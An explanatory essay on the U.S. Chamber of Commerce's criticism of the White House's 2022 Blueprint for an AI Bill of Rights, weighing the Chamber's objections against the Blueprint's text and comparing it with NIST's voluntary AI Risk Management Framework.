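# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

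## What was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and why did business care?

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on 4 October 2022. It lists five protections that OSTP thought Americans should have when software helps to decide whether they get a job, a loan, medical care or parole. Although it has no legal force, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, criticised it the same day, and in 2023 demanded federal records about who had written it and how agencies were using it. The dispute was partly about the document itself and partly about whether American AI policy should start with the rights of people affected by automated decisions or with voluntary risk management by the companies that build and use the systems.

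### The organisations involved

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, and the office also coordinates policy across federal agencies. It has no power to regulate companies. The Chamber preferred the approach of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards and also has no power to regulate companies. In 2022 NIST was drafting a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), as Congress had instructed.

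The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private association, despite its official-sounding name. Its *About Us* page describes it as the world's largest business organization, with members ranging from small firms and local chambers to industry associations and global corporations. *US Business Lobby Targets White House AI Ethics Proposal* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) called it a lobbying group for the country's biggest companies.

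The U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaks on AI through its Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC). According to the Chamber's *Our Mission* page, C_TEC lobbies by running working groups on artificial intelligence and data privacy, bringing regulators into off-the-record meetings with member companies, and sometimes drafting bills it wants Congress to pass. In February 2019 it gave Congress a model privacy law that member companies had helped to write. So by the time OSTP took up AI, C_TEC already had a position on the related subject of data privacy and was used to getting involved early in policymaking.

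### AI policy in Biden's first two years

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) grew out of civil rights policy. On his first day in office, 20 January 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 13985, which directed the whole federal government to root out inequity and advance racial justice. The Blueprint's foreword cites that order, and the order's influence is easy to see in the document's long definition of "equity" and its lists of underserved communities.

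OSTP's director and its deputy director for science and society called for a bill of rights in WIRED magazine on 8 October 2021. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that the country needed protection from powerful technologies, much as the original Bill of Rights had protected it from a powerful government. They suggested a right to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, freedom from pervasive surveillance, and a right to recourse when an algorithm does harm.

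Lander and Nelson also wrote about enforcement, which would have drawn a business reader's attention. The government might refuse to buy software that failed to respect the new rights, or require federal contractors to use only technology that complied. Congress and the agencies might adopt new laws and regulations to fill gaps, and states might copy them. Lander and Nelson presented these as possibilities, but they were running the office that would write the document. OSTP opened its inquiry at the same time, and a year of consultation followed.

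Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had begun a process that could lead to binding rules. In August 2022 its commissioners voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for comments before drafting a rule. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) put 95 numbered questions to the public. Several concerned algorithms, and in these the FTC asked whether new rules should forbid or limit automated decision systems that produce unfair or deceptive outcomes, and whether such rules should cover the whole economy or only some sectors. It also asked whether it should bar any system that produces discriminatory results, whatever data went into it.

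Much of business's interest was financial. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can fine a company for a first violation of a formal trade regulation rule. The Congressional Research Service noted in *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* that the agency had not adopted a wholly new rule of this kind in decades.

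Congress was considering its own bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have prohibited most companies from using personal data in discriminatory ways and required the largest data holders to submit impact assessments of their algorithms to the FTC. Individuals could have sued violators starting two years after enactment. In exchange, the bill would have preempted, or overridden, many state privacy laws. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak, and the full House never voted on it.

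The Chamber was unhappy with both efforts. Five days before the Blueprint appeared, C_TEC's vice president, Jordan Crenshaw, testified to a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* (2022), he asked Congress for a national privacy law that would truly override state laws, and objected that the ADPPA left too much state law in place and let the FTC bar some uses of data. He also wanted the FTC to hold off on general rules until NIST had finished its framework and Congress had acted. The Chamber was therefore already fighting over algorithms in Congress and at the FTC when the Blueprint came out.

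The Blueprint came out eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The AI that worried policymakers in Washington at the time was mostly software that scores and sorts people. The Blueprint's cases include a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", a loan-pricing system that charged more to applicants who had attended a historically Black college, and a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods because it reused its own earlier arrest data. Another was a model for predicting sepsis, used at hundreds of hospitals, that performed worse than its designer had promised. One exception is a case about apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

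### Five principles and a technical companion

OSTP states its five principles in three pages and addresses the reader as "you" in each principle. The technical companion that follows is about forty pages long and contains most of what a company would have to do. The table pairs each principle with one expectation from the companion.

| Principle | What people should have | One expectation |
|---|---|---|
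| Safe and effective systems | Protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work | Developers test a system before launch, in conditions close to real use, and it performs at least as well as the people it would replace |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Fair treatment regardless of race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits | Developers look for data that stands in for a protected trait, as a home address can for race, and remove it |
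| Data privacy | Built-in privacy, and a say over their own data | Employers do not monitor workplaces continuously, whether physical or digital |
| Notice and explanation | Knowledge that a system is in use and of how it reached its result | Where the stakes are high, as in criminal justice, organisations use only fully transparent models |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | A way to opt out where appropriate, and a person who can put errors right | No system intervenes directly in sentencing or medical care without human consideration |

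Some of these would burden businesses much more than others. Many developers already tested their systems carefully before launch, as OSTP acknowledges. A ban on continuous workplace monitoring would take away tools that employers were using, and a rule allowing only transparent models would exclude a large share of modern machine learning from high-stakes work.

For each principle, the companion explains the problem with real cases, sets out what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of laws, policies or business practices that already do something similar. On hiring discrimination, it describes the résumé tool above, which had learned its preferences from a mostly male workforce. OSTP expects developers to review the data and consider who might lose out at the design stage, then compare results across demographic groups before and after launch. If they find a gap, they should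 look for a model with a smaller one, and whoever runs the system should document any remaining gap and justify continuing to use it. If the gap can't be narrowed enough, the organisation should reconsider using the system at all. It should also give outside evaluators access and publish an impact assessment whenever possible. As existing examples, OSTP cites a questionnaire that large employers had developed for vetting hiring software, and federal guidance on how such software can break disability law.

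OSTP describes these expectations as a blueprint for further technical standards that others would tailor to particular sectors, and asks that the effort to meet them be proportionate to the potential harm. Still, they are specific enough that a legislator or procurement officer could adopt them with modest editing.

### What "non-binding" meant

In a legal disclaimer on the second page, OSTP calls the Blueprint a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The document does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how anyone should interpret one. Nobody has to comply with it, including federal agencies, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Its release on 4 October 2022 therefore created no new legal duties for American companies.

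The disclaimer also makes specific allowances for government. Police may need to adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods, and defence and intelligence agencies can follow their own AI principles instead of the Blueprint's. Other passages, on practicality, trade secrets and competing public interests, make vaguer allowances for companies.

### Why a lobby might worry anyway

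The Blueprint had no legal force, but OSTP intended it to influence binding laws and policies. OSTP wrote that the Blueprint "should be used to inform policy decisions" where existing law or policy gave no guidance. Few laws in 2022 dealt with AI by name, so there were many such gaps. OSTP also wrote that some of the protections would need new laws or policies before people could rely on them, though it took no position on any pending bill.

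The launch made the intention plainer. In a post that day, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, all of OSTP, told policymakers that they could codify the measures into law, and called the administration's first steps "only a down payment". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*, a fact sheet issued alongside, listed those steps agency by agency:

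- The Department of Labor published a guide to what the Blueprint meant for workers, and said it was stepping up enforcement of the rules that make employers report certain surveillance of union organising.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm made the decision.
- The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms used in clinical decisions.
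- The Department of Housing and Urban Development promised guidance on tenant-screening algorithms that might violate the Fair Housing Act.
- The administration as a whole would develop new policies for buying AI products, with attention to bias.

The FTC's August notice was on the list too, as was guidance on hiring software from the previous May.

The Blueprint does not deserve credit for all of these actions. Several came before it, and those with legal force relied on older statutes on civil rights, credit and consumer protection. The agencies could have continued without OSTP, but the Blueprint gave them a common vocabulary and showed publicly that the White House wanted more such actions. The fact sheet also presented the president as standing up to special interests and holding "big technology companies accountable".

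Procurement was probably the most direct way for the Blueprint to become binding on companies. A company that sells software to the government has to meet the terms of its contract, even if those terms came from a non-binding paper. Lander and Nelson had suggested using procurement this way a year earlier.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's statement that day, *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022), Crenshaw warned about some of the Blueprint's recommendations "if enacted into rules by policymakers". He was predicting how others would use the text, not claiming that it bound anyone. The prediction was reasonable, given what OSTP had written about filling gaps, but the statement offers no evidence that the rules would have done the damage he described.

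Other readers complained that the Blueprint was too weak. WRAL TechWire reported that it set out no specific enforcement actions, and quoted WIRED's description of it as "toothless" against big tech companies. Businesses were also divided. BSA (2022), a trade group for software companies, applauded the administration's work on the day of the launch, while the Chamber raised specific objections. Its first was that OSTP had defined "automated system" so broadly that the term could cover basic computing.

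## What did the Chamber object to, and does the Blueprint's text bear it out?

The Chamber made its case in two short documents. In its launch-day statement, Jordan Crenshaw criticised only one part of the Blueprint in any detail, its definition of "automated system". A week later, on 11 October, C_TEC's executive vice president, Tom Quaadman, wrote to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, in a letter posted online on 17 October (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). He objected to OSTP's consultation, its definitions, its call for outside evaluation of AI systems, and its decision to include data privacy.

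Both men framed the matter as a competition with other countries. Crenshaw accepted in his first sentence that the country must protect civil rights, but "in a way that still enables America to compete". Quaadman wrote that many of America's competitors did not value individual liberties, privacy and the rule of law, so the United States and its partners had to lead in AI while "fostering fairness". Neither explained how the Blueprint would make America lose the lead. Of Quaadman's four objections, only the one about definitions involves other countries, and it concerns allies.

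Neither man objected to the phrase "bill of rights", but Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did. He admired the document but told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that it was "probably a communications error" to give that name to non-binding advice.

### The consultation

Quaadman wrote that OSTP's process had lacked openness, and that its only request for information (RFI), a public notice inviting written comments, had concerned biometrics "and not artificial intelligence". Biometric systems recognise people, or infer things about them, from features such as their faces, voices and fingerprints. OSTP did issue only one RFI, and it was about biometrics. But the contrast with AI is odd, because OSTP (2021) described the subject as "AI-enabled biometric technologies".

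The public could also comment outside the RFI. On 10 November 2021 OSTP invited people to two online listening sessions on biometrics and six events on wider subjects: consumer protection, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, welfare and health care. It also gave an email address for comments on the planned bill of rights, so a lender could have written in about credit scoring. Still, email is a poor substitute for an RFI, in which an agency asks specific questions and the answers are recorded. The Blueprint's appendix lists all the RFI respondents but nobody who sent an email.

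In that appendix, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) counts 130 responses to the RFI and more than 300 participants in the listening sessions. C_TEC answered the RFI, as did Google, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Uber and several trade associations. OSTP also lists more than fifty companies and other groups that it met, including the Chamber, which appears both under its own name and as C_TEC's AI working group. OSTP says that some of these meetings were about the Blueprint and others gave only general background, but it doesn't say which. The list therefore shows that the Chamber had access to OSTP, but not that they discussed the Blueprint's contents.

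Business had a smaller part in the six panels. Think tanks, advocacy groups and the Mozilla Foundation co-hosted them, and no business association did. A few panellists came from industry, including people from the trade group TechNet, the hiring-software company Pymetrics and the online identity-verification company ID.me.

C_TEC had answered the RFI on 14 January 2022. In its seven-page response, it said it was committed to working with OSTP on an AI Bill of Rights (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). It praised many biometric products, from voice tools in hospitals to shops without checkouts, and asked for rules that reflected the risk of each use. It opposed moratoriums and blanket bans, but acknowledged that inaccurate systems could misidentify people and bring them into needless contact with the police. The Blueprint presented some of these examples more critically. C_TEC saw "great value"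 in facial recognition for supervising remote exams, while OSTP reported disabled law students' concern that proctoring software was more likely to flag them as suspicious, for instance because they needed longer breaks or used screen readers.

OSTP apparently never published a draft of the Blueprint. The appendix, which OSTP calls a full list of its public engagements, includes no draft for comment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint at OSTP, told Hendrix that the office had tried out ideas from the text within the government, on federal agencies, throughout the drafting. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* quoted a January 2023 letter in which two Republican committee chairs, Frank Lucas and James Comer, praised NIST for its "multiple public drafts" and faulted OSTP for not running a similar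 process.

Some of the Blueprint's supporters also had trouble telling what OSTP was planning. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that had backed the idea from early on, complained in *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* that OSTP's deputy director had promised the document for May 2022 and that the office had since gone quiet about next steps. On 20 June, CAIDP filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records that might explain the delay.

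So the Chamber had several chances to tell OSTP what it thought about AI, but OSTP never published a draft for it to respond to. That is a real shortcoming for a 73-page document with dozens of specific expectations, because an employer can't argue against a ban on continuous workplace monitoring without knowing that someone has proposed one. Quaadman's complaint would have been stronger if he had objected to the lack of a draft rather than relying so much on the subject of the RFI.

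In December, after the final Blueprint was published, OSTP official Sorelle Friedler told a Brookings audience that the office was still meeting companies to hear about their practices, according to the transcript in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

### What counts as an automated system

The dispute over definitions predates the Blueprint. In January 2022, C_TEC complained that OSTP's RFI did not fully define "biometric technologies". Venkatasubramanian recalled a lot of pushback on this point from people who already had a definition of biometrics and wanted OSTP to use it. He thought such disputes were unavoidable because everyone involved had a stake in what the definition covered.

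The Blueprint, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defines an automated system as "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy implementation, collect data, or otherwise interact with people or communities. Read alone, this definition would cover a pocket calculator in a benefits office. Crenshaw worried that such simple technology could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems, a reasonable concern if one reads only that sentence.

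OSTP then narrows the definition in two ways. It excludes "passive computing infrastructure", meaning intermediary technology (such as web hosting, networking, data storage and cybersecurity) that plays no part in decisions and collects no data. It also applies the Blueprint only to automated systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people's rights (including privacy and free speech), opportunities (including housing, credit and jobs), or access to critical resources or services (including health care and government benefits). Neither Crenshaw nor Quaadman mentioned this second limit, although OSTP repeats it in the last sentence of the definition they were criticising.

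The Blueprint does not apply to hosting a landlord's website, because web hosting is on its list of exclusions. If the hosting company also ran software that automatically removed its customers' posts, that software would probably be in scope, because the Blueprint lists automated content moderation among the systems that can affect free speech.

Suppose the landlord keeps a spreadsheet that scores applicants on income and past evictions and rejects anyone below a cut-off. The computing is very basic, but it determines who gets a home, and tenant-screening algorithms are among OSTP's own examples, so the Blueprint applies in full. At the Brookings event, Harlan Yu, who directs the civil rights group Upturn, described how such screening can go wrong. A tenant loses a job during the pandemic and falls behind on rent, and the landlord files for eviction. The tenant eventually pays, but data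 brokers keep selling the record of the filing to other landlords, who keep turning the tenant away. The harm to the tenant is much the same whether those landlords use a neural network or a spreadsheet.

A film recommender is harder to classify. It uses computation and interacts with people, so it is an automated system, but a bad suggestion does not deprive anyone of housing or health care. But privacy is also one of the protected rights, and OSTP's examples of systems with a potential privacy impact include those that use big data analytics "to build profiles or infer personal information about individuals". A streaming service that builds profiles from viewing histories comes close to that description and may meet it. OSTP never defines "meaningful", so readers must judge whether the effect qualifies.

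Only this part of the Chamber's complaint holds up. The scope test is clear for a web host or a tenant-screening spreadsheet, but for much ordinary consumer software it depends on the word "meaningfully", which the Blueprint doesn't define. OSTP's list of examples doesn't help much, since it includes wellness apps, smart home systems, traffic control and the electrical grid. Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the definition might not matter greatly while the Blueprint was non-binding, but would matter once someone attached requirements or liability to it, which was the situation Crenshaw had in mind.

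His claim about "the same oversight" is weaker. Besides its general call for proportionate effort, OSTP asks for explanations that reflect the level of risk and for more frequent monitoring of riskier systems. But it doesn't provide risk tiers, so a company would have to work out for itself how much less to do for a simple tool.

Quaadman's complaint about the words "not limited to" is weak. OSTP uses the phrase to introduce a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistics. The Blueprint's scope does not depend on technique, so a longer list would not have changed which systems it covers.

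OSTP chose this approach deliberately. Friedler explained at Brookings that technology changes too quickly for a definition based on how a system works. Venkatasubramanian argued that people can widen or narrow the meaning of "AI" to suit themselves. He told Hendrix that logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, "could be AI if you want to sell" it, and something else when you would rather not discuss it. Engler added in the same interview that many of the models that affect people most, such as those used in mortgage approval or property appraisal, are simple and might not feel like AI at all. A definition limited to complex systems would have excluded many of them.

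Quaadman also warned that the Blueprint's vocabulary could make it harder to agree on terms with allies. He didn't say which definition OSTP should have used, but an obvious candidate was the one agreed in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. That definition was part of a recommendation that the United States adopted. The Blueprint cites the recommendation and declares itself fully consistent with its principles, but doesn't use its definition. The European Union was still debating how to define AI in its planned law. The allies therefore had no single settled vocabulary for OSTP to disrupt, though OSTP could have explained how its term related to the OECD's.

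### Outside evaluators

Quaadman used the Blueprint's text least carefully in his third objection. In a quotation full of ellipses, he presented OSTP as asking for journalists and third-party auditors to get "unfiltered access to the full system", and he called this pointless while AI evaluations lacked any standardisation.

The quotation joins two sentences. In the first, OSTP asks that evaluators "such as researchers, journalists, ethics review boards, inspectors general, and third-party auditors" have access to a system and samples of its data, consistent with privacy, security, law and regulation, including intellectual property law. In the second, which contains the words about unfiltered access, OSTP asks for mechanisms to ensure that this access is timely, genuine and hard to revoke without good reason. Quaadman's ellipses remove the researchers, ethics boards and inspectors general,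 which makes the journalists more prominent. They also remove the legal conditions, which bear directly on what a company would fear most from such a provision.

OSTP did, however, call for "unfiltered access to the full system", which is a lot to ask of a company whose model is its main asset. In 2023 Prabhakar told Lucas and Comer that the Blueprint calls for measures to protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluate a system, according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. It does, but OSTP never explains how to give an evaluator full access while protecting the developer's secrets, or who would settle a disagreement about it.

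Quaadman said there were "no concrete standards and metrics" for auditing AI, and in October 2022 there was indeed no generally accepted auditing standard. This was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to make audits compulsory, because two auditors could examine the same hiring tool, measure different things and reach opposite conclusions. A company could then pick the more lenient auditor, and an honest company would not know in advance what it had to pass.

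But metrics did exist in some fields, and the Chamber had relied on them. In its January response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told OSTP that the best facial recognition systems were highly accurate across demographic groups, citing NIST tests that had found no detectable differences between groups in the false positive rates of the top-performing algorithms. C_TEC also asked for more federal money for such testing. NIST's work was independent evaluation with a concrete metric, though it was not an audit of systems in use. Venkatasubramanian also pointed to a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, with specific questions about governance, testing and validation for anyone implementing an AI system.

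Outsiders had also found serious faults without a common standard. An independent study found shortcomings in the sepsis model that hospitals were using. Another study, which OSTP also cites, examined a widely used algorithm for identifying patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used the cost of past care to predict future need. Because Black patients generally had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than white patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions. The researchers showed that predicting other targets, such as active chronic conditions, reduced the bias. Such work was useful, not "pointless". The lack of standards was a good reason to delay mandatory audits, but not to keep researchers out.

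The Chamber softened its position a little in 2023. When OSTP asked about oversight, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) said it might be appropriate for developers of higher-risk uses to release "some certification" explaining the standards they held themselves to. This would let developers choose their own standards and would not require an outside examiner.

In December 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and monitors its systems. Outside bodies can audit and certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certifying bodies so that their certificates mean roughly the same thing. Quaadman's sentence would therefore be wrong today. But these audits examine a company's management processes, so a certificate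 does not establish that a particular hiring model treats men and women alike, which is the kind of question OSTP wanted outsiders to be able to investigate.

### Privacy and AI

Quaadman's last objection was that OSTP had conflated data privacy with AI. He agreed that data is a significant part of AI but called privacy and AI "distinctly different issues". Privacy, he wrote, concerns how an individual's data is "used, shared, or communicated across sectors", while AI is "when the data is used within the sector". This distinction is hard to follow. A hospital that misuses a patient's records has violated that patient's privacy even if the records never leave the health sector, and companies routinely train AI on data from other sectors.

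A more sensible version of the argument is that privacy law mostly governs who may collect, keep and share personal data, and these questions arise whether or not anyone builds a model. Some of OSTP's own material supports this. One of its examples of a privacy harm is a breach at a data broker that exposed hundreds of thousands of people to possible identity theft, which didn't involve AI. Its expectations about short consent requests and manipulative web design would fit just as well in a general privacy bill. Separating privacy from AI also suited the Chamber, which wanted a national privacy law but only voluntary frameworks for AI.

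The argument for treating them together is that automated systems create privacy problems that rules on collection alone can't solve. A model can infer something sensitive, such as a disability, from data that looked harmless when a company gathered it. OSTP therefore counts data as sensitive if someone can use it to make such an inference. It describes companies that use software to track employees' discussions of union activity, and says an insurer might consult a person's social media when setting life insurance rates. In each case the harm depends on both collecting the data and analyzing it. If a person withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on their data, traces of the data may remain in the model even after the company erases the original file, and OSTP expects the company to deal with the model too.

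The connection between automated systems and privacy predates the Blueprint. OSTP traces its principles partly to a 1973 report on computers and citizens' rights by a federal advisory committee on "automated personal data systems". In January 2022, nine months before Quaadman's letter, the Chamber itself warned OSTP that even highly accurate biometric technology, combined with surveillance cameras, could track people in ways that infringed their privacy. The second of the seven principles it recommended for governing facial recognition was to protect privacy and personal data.

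## Why did the Chamber prefer NIST's voluntary framework, and did the two documents conflict?

When the Blueprint came out, the Chamber was already backing the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had been developing since July 2021 and would finish less than four months later. The Chamber liked that companies had helped shape NIST's framework and that each could decide for itself how much risk to accept. Legal force doesn't explain the preference, because companies would be free to ignore either document.

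### How the AI RMF works

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of a defence bill. The idea had support in both parties. At a September 2022 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Haley Stevens, and its senior Republican, Randy Feenstra, both credited their committee with the law.

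NIST gave the public more to comment on than OSTP had. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It published the framework on 26 January 2023.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It wants AI systems to be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed. It sorts the work of getting there into four functions, which are easiest to follow with an example. Take a company that makes software for ranking job applicants:

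- **Govern** applies throughout. Managers assign responsibility for the tool, work out which laws apply to it and set the company's policy on risk.
- **Map** means understanding the setting. Staff write down what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it might harm, including applicants who never see it.
- **Measure** means testing. Staff check whether the tool's rankings are accurate and whether it treats some groups worse than others.
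- **Manage** means acting on the results. The company decides whether to release the tool and which problems to fix first, and plans how to monitor it and shut it off if it fails.

These functions are general, so NIST suggests writing "profiles" that adapt them to a particular use. *AI RMF Profiles* gives a hiring profile as one example. Profiles can also describe an organisation's current practices or the ones it is aiming for, so managers can compare the two to see what they still have to do.

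### What each document asks of a hiring tool

Suppose the tool recommends 30 of every 100 male applicants for interview, but 21 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a 1978 rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treated anything below 80% as evidence of a discriminatory effect.

Under the AI RMF, the maker would document the gap and weigh it against the company's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance" but tells companies to follow any limits set by existing law and professional rules, and otherwise to define a reasonable limit themselves. OSTP doesn't set a maximum gap either.

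| Question about the tool | NIST's answer in the AI RMF | OSTP's answer in the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the gap is acceptable? | The company, within the law | The company, after looking for a fairer model and justifying what remains |
| Who checks the tool? | Internal experts who did not build it, outside assessors, or both | The company and independent evaluators |
| Who sees the results? | The company documents them and shares what suits each audience | The public, whenever possible |
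| What can a rejected applicant expect? | A way to report problems and appeal | Notice that a system was involved, an explanation, and a person who can reconsider the decision |

The two lists of tasks overlap a good deal. The documents differ more in their audience, since OSTP addressed the applicant and NIST addressed the company. In his House testimony, Crenshaw said NIST's framework would help companies assess "the risk with which they are comfortable". In hiring, though, applicants bear much of the risk and have no say in how much of it the company accepts.

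NIST counts harm to individuals as a risk and calls its framework "rights-preserving", so a conscientious company following it could do nearly everything OSTP wanted. But a less conscientious company could measure a risk, decide it was tolerable, document that decision and still say it was using the framework.

NIST also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that companies could game or oversimplify existing measures. That supports Quaadman's complaint about the lack of auditing standards, although NIST still wanted companies to measure what they could.

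### The Chamber's case

Crenshaw testified on 29 September 2022, before the Blueprint came out, so he was explaining what the Chamber wanted from AI policy in general, not responding to the Blueprint.

Crenshaw argued first for flexibility, because AI was changing quickly and he thought voluntary tools could build trust without holding the technology back. His example was self-driving cars. More than two dozen developers had sent voluntary safety assessments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, and he said these had given the public valuable information. But the agency can also order recalls, and in 2021 it had ordered companies to report certain crashes. Crenshaw himself said that "existing regulatory mechanisms" complemented the assessments. His example therefore supports combining voluntary and binding measures more strongly than it supports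 relying on voluntary measures alone.

Crenshaw also wanted policy to differ by sector and build on existing law. Civil rights law already covers employers who discriminate through software, and a general AI statute might duplicate that law or clash with it. He accepted that there could be gaps, and asked Congress to oversee a survey of existing rules that it had ordered under the American COMPETE Act. The case for sector-specific policy is probably his best argument, but it doesn't favour NIST's framework over the Blueprint, because NIST describes its framework as "non-sector-specific" and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy calls the Blueprint "sector-agnostic". Both agencies expected more specific guidance to follow.

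Crenshaw thought the market would help too, because worry about legal liability gives companies a reason to manage AI risks. But that incentive comes from the law as much as the market, and it works only if people can sue and know they have grounds to. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to sue, which is one reason OSTP wanted companies to give notice.

He praised NIST's process, which by then included two workshops and three rounds of written feedback, and said other agencies should follow it. The Chamber would soon contrast that process with the Blueprint's.

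To support replacing state privacy laws with a national one, he cited an estimate that fifty different state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion. He also cited a Chamber survey in which nearly a quarter of small businesses planned to use AI, and 80% of those said that limiting access to data would harm them. His more interesting point was that companies may need sensitive data to check whether their systems are fair. An employer can't compare a tool's results by race without information about applicants' race. That is a reason to write privacy law carefully, but Congress could protect fairness testing without overriding state law.

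The main argument against the Chamber's approach is that companies can ignore voluntary guidance. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described American regulation of AI as "minimal or nonexistent", so a company that ignored the guidance faced few legal consequences unless an older law applied. OSTP itself accepted that some of the Blueprint's protections would need new laws or policies.

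Crenshaw conceded part of this. He told the subcommittee that the framework could help only if the people who build AI and oversee its use had it, and that smaller businesses usually lacked the time to look for it. He proposed that the government publicise it. That would help firms that had never heard of the AI RMF, but it would not change the behaviour of a firm that had read it and decided that testing cost too much. Such a firm might be able to undercut its more careful competitors.

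The Blueprint had the same weakness, but OSTP at least hoped that binding rules would follow, whereas Crenshaw had asked the FTC to wait.

### "Conflicting" or "not contradictory"?

Two House Republicans, Science Committee chair Frank Lucas and Oversight Committee chair James Comer, took up the comparison in a letter to Prabhakar on 20 January 2023, six days before NIST published its framework. According to MeriTalk, they said the Blueprint conflicted with the AI RMF "in numerous instances", including on how to define AI and what makes a system trustworthy. They asked 17 questions, including whom OSTP had worked with, and wanted answers by the end of the month. Heather Vaughan, a Science Committee spokesperson, told FedScoop that competing guidance could "muddy the waters" for industry, universities and governments.

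Prabhakar replied that the documents were "not contradictory". In a letter that FedScoop obtained that summer, she explained that the Blueprint does not define AI and covers the broader category of automated systems. Alondra Nelson had already called the two "complementary frameworks" at the AI RMF's launch, and said NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint. Lucas was not persuaded and told FedScoop that any discrepancy could confuse industry.

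Press coverage made the definitions harder to compare. FedScoop gave the Blueprint's term as "autonomous systems", but OSTP wrote "automated systems". "Autonomous" suggests software that acts on its own, while OSTP meant to include a landlord's scoring spreadsheet. FedScoop also quoted NIST as referring to "human-defined objectives", but NIST's published definition does not contain "human-defined".

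NIST's definition covers any engineered or machine-based system that works towards given objectives by producing "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that affect real or virtual environments. NIST adapted it from the OECD's 2019 wording and an international standard. Quaadman had worried about agreeing on terms with allies, and NIST showed that an American agency could start from the allies' terms.

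Prabhakar was right that OSTP and NIST were defining different things. Still, the definitions do lead to different coverage:

- A program that only records employees' keystrokes falls under the Blueprint, because it collects data and affects their privacy. It makes no prediction or decision, so it probably isn't an AI system in NIST's sense.
- A model that predicts when a factory pump will wear out is an AI system to NIST. The Blueprint wouldn't normally apply, unless a failure could endanger people.
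- A hiring tool that learns from past applications falls under both.
- The landlord's spreadsheet falls under the Blueprint. Read literally, NIST's definition might include it as well, since it produces decisions for a set objective, but NIST contrasts AI with traditional software and probably didn't have spreadsheets in mind.

The two documents' principles are more alike than their definitions. OSTP's concerns about safety, discrimination, privacy and explanation have counterparts among NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. The right to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead has no counterpart there, though NIST provides for appeals.

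The two documents would conflict only if a company had to break one's advice to follow the other's, and it is hard to find such a case. The closest probably concerns opaque models. OSTP expects organisations to use only fully transparent models where the stakes are very high, while NIST lets a company weigh transparency against other qualities, such as accuracy. But a company that chose a transparent model would satisfy both. Lucas and Comer were therefore wrong to call the documents conflicting, though Vaughan was right that they could cause confusion, because a well-meaning company had to read two federal documents with different vocabularies and had no official guide to which one a regulator might consult.

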